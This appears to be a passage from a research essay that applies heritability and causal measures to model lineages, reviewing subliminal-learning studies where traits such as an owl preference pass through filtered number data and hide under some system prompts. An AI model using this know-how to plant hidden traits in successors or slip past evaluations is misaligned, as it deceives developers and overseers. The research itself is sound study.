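The retention factor was 0.556 for the first step and averaged about 0.90 for the later steps. If every step had retained only 0.556, 0.3% of the effect would have remained at generation ten. The first step was different because the teacher had trained on sentences about owls, while every student trained on numbers. A retention factor from one step can therefore predict a whole lineage only if the later steps use the same process.

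Average retention rose even among the later steps, from 0.86 between generations one and five to 0.93 between five and ten. The probe readings fell along a smooth curve, by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. Vo and colleagues fitted this curve to the first seven generations and predicted the next three to within 0.002. But ten generations are too few to tell whether the owls would eventually disappear from the answers or settle at a low level.

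Two control lineages help rule out other explanations. In the first, the parent was an untreated copy of the base model, and its descendants' probe readings stayed close to zero. This lineage ended after two generations, so later generations have no matched control. In the second, the teacher named owls in every test answer but mostly wrote words instead of numbers, so few of its answers passed the filter. Its students did not detectably acquire the preference.

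### Chance in a designed process

The second control lineage failed because of its random seed. All eight teachers named owls in every test answer, but the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Vo and colleagues trained on everything that passed, so the first student received 444 examples from the teacher with the lowest pass rate, whereas it would have received almost 29,000 from the teacher with the highest.

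The number of examples matters a great deal. Students trained on only 444 examples from a successful teacher named owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the full set. Both figures come from an older set of questions, on which the untreated model scored 2.5%.

Seeds can therefore determine whether a trait passes on at all, even when a researcher has designed every other part of the process. Unlike the odds in segregation, these odds can't be known in advance. This variation also makes the averages above unrepresentative. Vo and colleagues chose one of their three lineages beforehand and the other two because a high proportion of their data passed the filter. If the six teachers with high pass rates all retained 0.556 and the other two retained nothing, the average would be 0.42, which matches none of the eight.

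### Hidden and expressed traits

The retention factor can also depend on the prompt used in the test. Vo and colleagues trained and tested their students with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. They then tested the tenth generation with two other prompts.

| System prompt during the test | Teachers naming an owl | Generation ten naming an owl |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 100% | 21.1% |
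| "You are ChatGPT…" | 97% | 1.7% |
| Empty | 80% | 0% |

With the empty prompt, the retention factor was zero by this measure, but the probe still read positive for every question, at about 0.27 times the teachers' readings. The trait could be present inside the network without appearing in its answers.

A positive probe reading is not enough to establish this, because students in the failed control lineage had readings about as high with the default prompt as the successful students did with the empty prompt. A steering test is more persuasive. The researchers took the direction in which the tenth generation had moved and added it to the untreated model, which then named owls in 18.9% of its answers with an empty prompt. The corresponding directions from the two control lineages, added at the same strength, produced no owls. But the researchers had measured the students' direction with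 the default prompt, so the test shows that the students had learned something that can produce owls, not that it was fully active when the prompt was empty.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the same dependence on prompts in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher whose prompt expressed a love of wolves. With rank-32 adapters, the students named wolves 50.4% of the time with the default prompt used in training, 19.9% with a ChatGPT prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. The figure before training was 8.9%.

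They traced the effect to particular words by switching the adapter on and off at different positions in the text. For cats and eagles, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else had little effect. If the same is true of owls, deleting the default prompt removes the words where the training mainly acts. A developer who tests a derivative only without a system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears when someone restores the prompt.

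### When the data show the trait openly

Traits can last longer when they appear in the training text. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models with one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model answered questions about personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In most of the experiments, each generation restarted from the initial model, as in the owl lineages. A separate language model scored the trait from 1 to 100.

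With 250 or 1,000 new answers per generation, the score for a mystical, effusive style stayed roughly constant, so the retention factor was close to 1 at each step. Given enough initial data as well, the style could last for at least 20 generations. With fewer new answers, traits usually faded.

The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth generation or later, its score was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model. This happened in only 12 of 270 trials that used documents instead of conversations. Amplification was also fragile in the conversation experiments. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth generation when it had trained on 26. Of ten repeats with the same first model and new seeds, none reproduced the growth of this trait and five reproduced the growth of flattery. Some of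 these failures are expected because the researchers chose to repeat runs with unusually high scores.

The exception was continual training with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which traits often grew until they reached an extreme. DPO makes chosen answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Here, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and each generation continued from the latest weights instead of restarting.

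A retention factor, t, can describe such growth because, unlike a share of variance, it can exceed 1. If each generation's distance from the initial model is a fifth larger than its parent's, t is 1.2, and a 10-point difference becomes about 25 points after five generations. When Roe and colleagues started every generation from the initial model instead, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second generation. Whether a trait fades or grows can therefore depend on which weights each generation starts from, even when the first parent is the same.

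### The dispute over low-rank training

Training with low-rank adapters also affects how much of a trait passes through unrelated data. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of this method because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. In the wolf experiment, students named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

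In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they interpret this differently. They argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal signals in roughly one direction, and that the student learns to shift its own signals the same way. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its tendency to name the animal. Students learned even random directions, but these produced no recognisable trait.

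This account can partly predict which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5, how well a direction made an untrained model name the animal correlated at 0.752 with the student's later preference for it. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not acquire a preference for any of them. Blank and colleagues also found that the training algorithm mattered. The effect appeared with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, where a few very large adjustments outweighed the consistent ones. They acknowledge that other researchers have obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, a result they could not replicate.

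Later experiments suggest that low-rank training makes the effect easier to produce but isn't essential. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students acquired the preference at every adapter rank and under full fine-tuning when they had enough data. Under full fine-tuning, students acquired a preference for dogs only with a million examples, whereas Nief and colleagues had used 10,000.

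*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained a model that handles both text and images on 100,000 number sequences. On average, training multiplied the probability of the teacher's preferred answer by about 48 at rank 8 and by about 31 at rank 256, so the effect was only slightly weaker at the high rank. Measuring probability is more sensitive than counting answers, because a 31-fold increase from 0.01% would still leave the answer at only 0.31%. Students that had learned a preference for cats through full fine-tuning also still generated cats more often than the original model. The experiments use different models and measures, but calling the effect an artifact now seems too strong.

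Vo and colleagues' tests also show how easily one could blame a student's adapter for an effect of its training data. When they gave the teacher a rank-64 adapter, its first student named owls only 1.7% of the time, but this teacher had written about owls in most of its number answers, and only 14.9% of those answers passed the filter. When they compared students trained on the same number of examples, the rate depended on which teacher produced the data, not on the student's adapter. With the original teacher's numbers, rank-16 students named owls 15.0% of the time and rank-64 students 12.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. With the rank-64 teacher's numbers, even a rank-16 student named owls only 1.7% of the time.

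### Does retention escape the problems of heritability?

Retention factors vary with the trait, the recipe and the test, but they don't depend on how many developers use each recipe or which bases they pair it with. In the worked table, changing only these pairings moved the base's share of the variance from 0.90 to 0.10, but the retention factor for a particular parent and recipe would have been the same in both populations. Another laboratory can also repeat a retention experiment under the same conditions, but nobody can hold the habits of thousands of developers constant.

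The advantage disappears if a researcher averages retention over the recipes in use. Suppose refusal has a retention factor of 0.9 under one recipe and 0.3 under another. The average is 0.78 if 80% of developers use the first recipe and 0.42 if only 20% do. A single figure for the retention of refusal would therefore change with the popularity of each recipe, just as heritability does.

Choices within a single method of distillation can decide whether a student acquires a trait. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned a task with numerical answers and then wrote lists of words, and a filter removed any digits from the lists. A student acquired the skill when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, but not when it trained only on the words the teacher had written.

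A teacher's output probabilities can also contain information about a trait that its text doesn't. In one test in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, students trained on the probabilities of a teacher that preferred bears. None of the text mentioned animals, but excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the training calculation sharply reduced the transfer of this preference. Knowing only that a student was trained on a teacher's output is therefore not enough to predict how much of a trait it retains.

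Nearly all of these figures come from lineages that restarted from the original weights, so the trait could pass only through the training data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the offspring starts with the treated parent's weights, and retention could be much higher, especially if the new data have little to do with the trait. A laboratory could measure this retention by training an owl teacher and a placebo copy on the same legal documents, then asking both about animals with and without the default prompt.

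## Causal measures that could replace heritability

A retention factor describes one trait, one parent and one recipe, and a base effect compares two base models. Heritability is attractive partly because it describes a whole population with a single number. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several other single-number measures for populations that measure causes instead of resemblance. The refusal examples are a good test of these measures because we know what every base and recipe does.

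### What makes something a cause

Most of these proposals use the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causation. On this account, a variable is a cause if an ideal intervention on it, one that changes nothing else at that moment, would change the effect. Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, illustrate the difference between intervening and observing. Mud in a garden is evidence that it has rained, but muddying the garden with a hose does not make it rain.

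By this test, base models and recipes are both causes of refusal, since changing either one can change the score. It is harder to say how much each matters. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which a fire needs both oxygen and a lit match. Striking a match almost always starts a fire because oxygen is nearly always present, while supplying oxygen rarely does because people seldom strike matches. We therefore consider the match more important, but we would consider oxygen more important in a chamber of inert gas where a machine struck matches all day. A cause's importance can depend on how common the other causes are, even when we define importance by interventions.

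### Fisher's two averages

Fisher made a similar distinction in 1930, when he defined two averages for a gene variant. The *average excess* compares the trait in two parts of the population, one with the variant and one with the alternative. Each part includes half of the individuals who have one copy of each. The *average effect* is how much the trait would change, per replacement, if an experimenter replaced one variant with the other without changing the environment or the mating system. Lee and Chow argue that Fisher meant to separate correlation from causation.

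In their example, 40 organisms have no copy of a variant, 40 have one and 20 have two. The first copy raises the trait by 3 units and the second lowers it by 2, so the groups score 0, 3 and 1, counting from the first group's value. The 20 organisms with two copies and half of those with one copy average 2 units. The other 60 organisms average 1 unit. The average excess is the difference, 1 unit. The average effect is slightly smaller, 6/7 of a unit.

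The geneticist Douglas Falconer noticed in 1985 that replacing genes at random doesn't give Fisher's figure. In this example it would give 4/3. Lee and Chow explain that random replacement also changes how often the variants occur together. To keep that pattern constant, the experimenter has to add four first copies for every three second copies, which gives (4 × 3 − 3 × 2)/7 = 6/7. So even a measure based on experiments depends on which interventions the researcher includes.

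For models, the average excess corresponds to the 36-point difference between the matched families, which is also what a regression of refusal on the base alone would give. The average effect corresponds to the 20 points from swapping the base under a fixed recipe. But suppose the two bases were identical, both scoring 80 with recipe 1 and 60 with recipe 2. With 90% matching, their families would still average 78 and 62, a 16-point difference due entirely to the recipes. Lee and Chow reject one possible definition of the average effect for this reason. It would let organisms change environment along with their genes, so it could give a nonzero effect for genes that have none.

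They make an exception for environments that the genes cause. If a gene lets people digest milk, and drinking milk makes them taller, the extra height is part of the gene's effect. Likewise, if developers choose a recipe because of how the weights behave, the 36 points are the *total effect* of replacing the base and the 20 points are its *direct effect*.

### Genes as treatments in a trial

In *Causal complexity in human research*, the behavioural geneticists Madole and Harden (2023) defend their 2022 proposal to treat genetic causes as average causal effects. They compare siblings who inherited different gene copies to patients who received different treatments in a clinical trial, because gene copies, like treatments, are assigned at random. The average difference can be causal even if the gene's effect varies between people, its average effect is different elsewhere and its mechanism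 is unknown. Woodward and two co-authors agreed on this point in one of the 23 published commentaries.

Other commentators questioned whether genes are like a single treatment. Researchers often combine many variants into a *polygenic score*, and two people can have the same score with different variants. Lynch and colleagues compared this to a drug whose pills each contain a random selection from thousands of weak ingredients. Madole and Harden reply that social programmes vary too. The Perry Preschool Project combined classes, home visits and parents' groups, and nobody can say which part helped the children later in life. Their reply is a good defence of the claim that polygenic scores can have an average effect, but they concede that the mixture makes the mechanism harder to find.

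A base model is an unusually uniform treatment, because everyone who downloads it gets the same file. Training recipes vary more, since two developers who both say they do safety training may use very different data. Two base models can also differ in several ways at once, as OLMo-7B and T5-11B did.

The size of an effect is more useful than its share of the variance, as another dispute shows. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objected that a polygenic score for education explains less than 5% of the differences in schooling within families. Madole and Harden answer that 5% of the variance is equivalent to a gap of 0.46 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which would be a success for many social programmes. The base's share of 0.10 in the compensating population is misleading in the same way.

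However, an average causal effect can't fully replace heritability. It doesn't compare the importance of the base with that of the recipe, and it can hide large effects that cancel each other out, as in the earlier example with crossing reaction norms.

### Giving every model the same base

Lu and Bourrat use a *structural causal model*, which has an equation for each variable and a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To intervene on the base, a researcher replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

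They apply this to plants with two genotypes at three temperatures. The first genotype grows to 5, 10 and 15 units, and the second to 15, 20 and 25. The variance is 41.7 and the heritability is 0.6. If all the plants had the same genotype, whichever of the two it was, the variance would fall by 60%, to 16.7. In this simple case, heritability is the fraction of the variance that would disappear.

This interpretation fails when genotype and environment interact. If the second genotype instead grows to 27, 20 and 13 units, the heritability is 0.503. Giving every plant the first genotype would reduce the variance by 66%, but giving every plant the second would reduce it by only 34%. The biologist Lancelot Hogben raised this problem with Fisher in the 1930s. The average of the two reductions equals the heritability, but Lu and Bourrat see little use for that average, because anyone who intervenes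 has to choose one genotype.

Gene-environment covariance causes a different problem, as the refusal example shows. If every developer had to use base A, the result would depend on whether they kept their recipes or chose new ones to suit A, as developers who already use it do. Requiring base B instead would give the same variances.

| Pairing | Current variance | Variance if developers keep their recipes | Variance if they adapt their recipes |
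|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 360 | 100 (72% lower) | 36 (90% lower) |
| Even | 200 | 100 (50% lower) | 100 (50% lower) |
| Compensating | 40 | 100 (150% higher) | 36 (10% lower) |

In the compensating population, the bases and recipes offset each other, so giving the models a common base could make them less alike. The figure of −150% makes no sense as a share, but it is correct as a forecast and would be useful to anyone who wants derivative models to behave consistently.

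The scores can't show which of the last two columns applies. Lu and Bourrat explain that a covariance is compatible with an arrow from genotype to environment, an arrow in the other direction or a common cause of both. If the base does not influence the choice of recipe, a researcher can estimate the base effect from public models by averaging over the recipes:

average score if every model had base b = Σ (average score of b with recipe r) × (share of all models using r)

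In the matching population, this gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80 for base A and 60 for base B. The difference of 20 points is the correct base effect, and the researcher finds it without training any models.

This method needs examples of every combination of base and recipe, but in a sample of 1,000 models from the matching population, only about 50 would combine base A with recipe 2. If the matching were perfect, there would be none, and the method could not separate the base's effect from the recipe's. The estimate would also be wrong if developers who use base A share some other, unrecorded habit that affects refusal. A crossed experiment avoids both problems but costs much more.

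A structural model can also answer questions about individuals. For example, a derivative of base B that scores 70 with recipe 1 would have scored 90 with A's weights. Lu and Bourrat draw too strong a conclusion from their own example, a plant 20 units tall that would have been 10 units tall with the other genotype. They conclude that its genotype determines 50% of its height, but a comparison with a third genotype could give a different percentage.

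### Heritability as range of influence

A different approach measures how much control a cause gives over its effect. Bourrat (2020), in *Causation and Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Heritability*, compares the on/off switch of a radio with its tuning dial. The dial has a larger *range of influence* because it can select many stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off.

Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, interprets heritability as a range of influence and measures it with information theory. The *entropy* of a trait, H(Y), is the uncertainty about its value in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information that a cause carries is the reduction in this uncertainty when an intervention sets the cause to a known value:

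I(Y; B̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | B̂)

B is the base model in our case, and the hat means that an intervention has set it. Dividing the information by H(Y) gives the counterpart of heritability.

In the worked table, an experimenter who chooses each base and recipe equally often gets a score of 90 a quarter of the time, 70 half the time and 50 a quarter of the time. The entropy of the score is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Once we know the base, two equally likely scores remain, so the entropy falls to 1 bit and the base provides 0.5 bit of information about the score. The next table repeats the calculation for the example with crossing reaction norms, where the only scores are 90 and 50.

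| | Worked table | Crossing reaction norms |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the score | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Information from the base alone | 0.5 bit | 0 bits |
| Information from the base once the recipe is known | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The variance share does not capture how the score depends on the base in the last row, where the reaction norms cross. Knowing the base alone does not help predict the score, but knowing both the base and the recipe is enough to predict it exactly.

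However, information measures are a poor choice for trait scores because they ignore the size of a difference. Scores of 71, 70, 70 and 69 would give the same 0.5 bit as scores of 90, 70, 70 and 50. A tiny change in one score can also change the measure a lot. If base B scored 71 instead of 70 with recipe 1, all four scores would differ and the base would carry 1 bit instead of 0.5. Bourrat acknowledges that information leaves out the strength of a cause and recommends also calculating the variance when a trait is quantitative. With even interventions, the base's share of the variance is again 0.5.

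He also suggests measuring interaction by the extra information that one cause provides once the other is known. The worked table is a counterexample. Knowing the recipe adds 0.5 bit to the information the base provides, even though there is no interaction, since the base effect is 20 points under both recipes. The extra 0.5 bit arises only because two of the combinations both happen to score 70.

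### Why the same cause gets different values

Bourrat is mainly concerned with *locality*, the fact that a heritability estimate applies only to the population it was calculated from. In his hypothetical example, three genotypes have the same effect on the risk of skin cancer and a fourth raises it. In a population with equal numbers of the first three, genotype carries 0 bits of information about risk. If the fourth replaces one of them, it carries 0.92 bits, and if all four are equally common, it carries 0.81, although each genotype's effect is the same in every population. Bourrat explains this with the philosopher Kenneth Waters's distinction between *potential* and *actual* difference makers. The fourth genotype is always a potential difference maker, but it is an actual one only in populations where some individuals have it and others don't.

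Values can also differ because the causal relationship changes with the background, which Bourrat describes as low *stability*. The Huntington's mutation causes the disease whatever the person's background. The mutation behind malignant hyperthermia is usually harmless, but it can cause a lethal fever under general anaesthesia. The base effect in the worked table is stable across the two recipes, but the base effect with crossing reaction norms is not.

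Lewontin considered locality a strong reason not to interpret heritability causally. Bourrat replies that the same argument would rule out much of science. When researchers repeated a set of psychology experiments, fewer than 40% of the results held up, and unstable relationships may be one reason. He recommends treating local findings as causal but stating the population and background they come from. His view of causation is reasonable, but it doesn't make a heritability estimate more useful to a developer whose recipe lies outside that background.

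### Twins with different base models

The newest proposal is the *counterfactual heritability* in *Heritability*, the 2026 paper behind the two-gene examples of H² and h². It imagines that each individual has a twin in exactly the same environment whose genotype is drawn afresh from the population. If Y is the individual's score and Y′ is the twin's, then

ξ = Var(Y − Y′)/(2Var(Y))

In the worked table, half the twins have the other base and differ by 20 points, so the average squared difference is 200 and ξ is 200/400 = 0.5. When the reaction norms cross, half the twins differ by 40 points, so ξ is 800/800 = 1. In that case, the usual formula gives a heritability of zero.

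The two formulas treat interaction in opposite ways. In a letter, Fisher wrote that geneticists "make a present to the environmentalists" of any variation that genes and environment produce only in combination. Counterfactual heritability counts that variation as genetic. But the same calculation for the recipe also gives 1, because a different recipe would change the score just as much. The two values add to 2, so they cannot be shares of a whole.

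When base and recipe covary, ξ and the share of variance between families can rank populations in opposite orders. If developers choose recipes for reasons unrelated to the weights, the twin's base has to come from models with the same recipe. With 90% matching or 90% compensation, the twin has a different base only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the average squared difference is 0.18 × 400 = 72. ξ is therefore 72/(2 × 360) = 0.10 in the matching population and 72/(2 × 40) = 0.90 in the compensating population, whereas the shares between families were 0.90 and 0.10.

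Counterfactual heritability is also hard to estimate in organisms, because nobody can observe one individual with two genotypes in the same environment. Researchers can usually work out only a range. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is 0.45, but the data show only that it lies between 0.39 and 1. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) relates the measure to Falconer's formula for twin studies, which compares the correlations of identical and non-identical twins.

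Developers can come much closer to creating the imagined twins by swapping the base while keeping the training examples and their order the same, although the same seed may not have the same chance effects in two different networks. But a laboratory that has done this for each pair of bases and each recipe already has the individual effects, and combining them into ξ would only discard information.

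### Do causal shares depend on the choice of interventions?

All of these shares depend on the list of bases and recipes. Suppose a company releases base A a second time under another name, and an experimenter uses the three listed bases equally often. Two thirds of the models now have A's weights, so the base's share of the variance falls from 0.50 to 0.47 and its information falls from 0.50 to 0.46 bits, even though the models behave as before and A still refuses 20 points more than B.

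Widening the range of recipes can move two causal measures in opposite directions. In an earlier example, replacing recipe 2 with one that removes most refusals lowered the base's share of the variance from 0.50 to 0.10. The same change would raise the base's information about the score from 0.5 bit to 1 bit, because each combination of base and recipe would then have a different score.

The statisticians who proposed counterfactual heritability regard this dependence as an advantage, because heritability is meant to describe a particular population. Their reasoning holds when a natural population exists and someone wants to describe it. With designed models, a researcher often has to choose the list, so the share partly reflects that choice. Giving every item equal weight does not make the list neutral, as the example of the renamed base shows.

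A base effect also depends on interventions, but stating one means specifying which two base models are compared and under which training recipe. No single causal measure can replace heritability for every purpose, so researchers should choose one that suits the decision they need to make.

| Question | Measure | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will new models from existing families score? | Family averages and the variance share of the base | Scores and base models for a representative sample | Developers change their recipes or pair them with different bases |
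| Which base should a developer choose? | Base effect under the intended recipe | Each candidate base trained with that recipe, using several seeds | The ranking can reverse under another recipe |
| Which recipe should a developer choose? | Recipe effect on the chosen base | Each candidate recipe applied to that base, using several seeds | The ranking can reverse on another base |
| Will a trait persist over generations? | Retention factor at each step | Offspring of treated and untreated parents, tested with several prompts | Retention changes with the recipe and with the weights each generation starts from |
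| Why has the population average changed? | Selection and transmission terms of the Price equation | Scores of parents and offspring, and the number of derivatives per parent | The equation cannot predict which recipes developers will use next |
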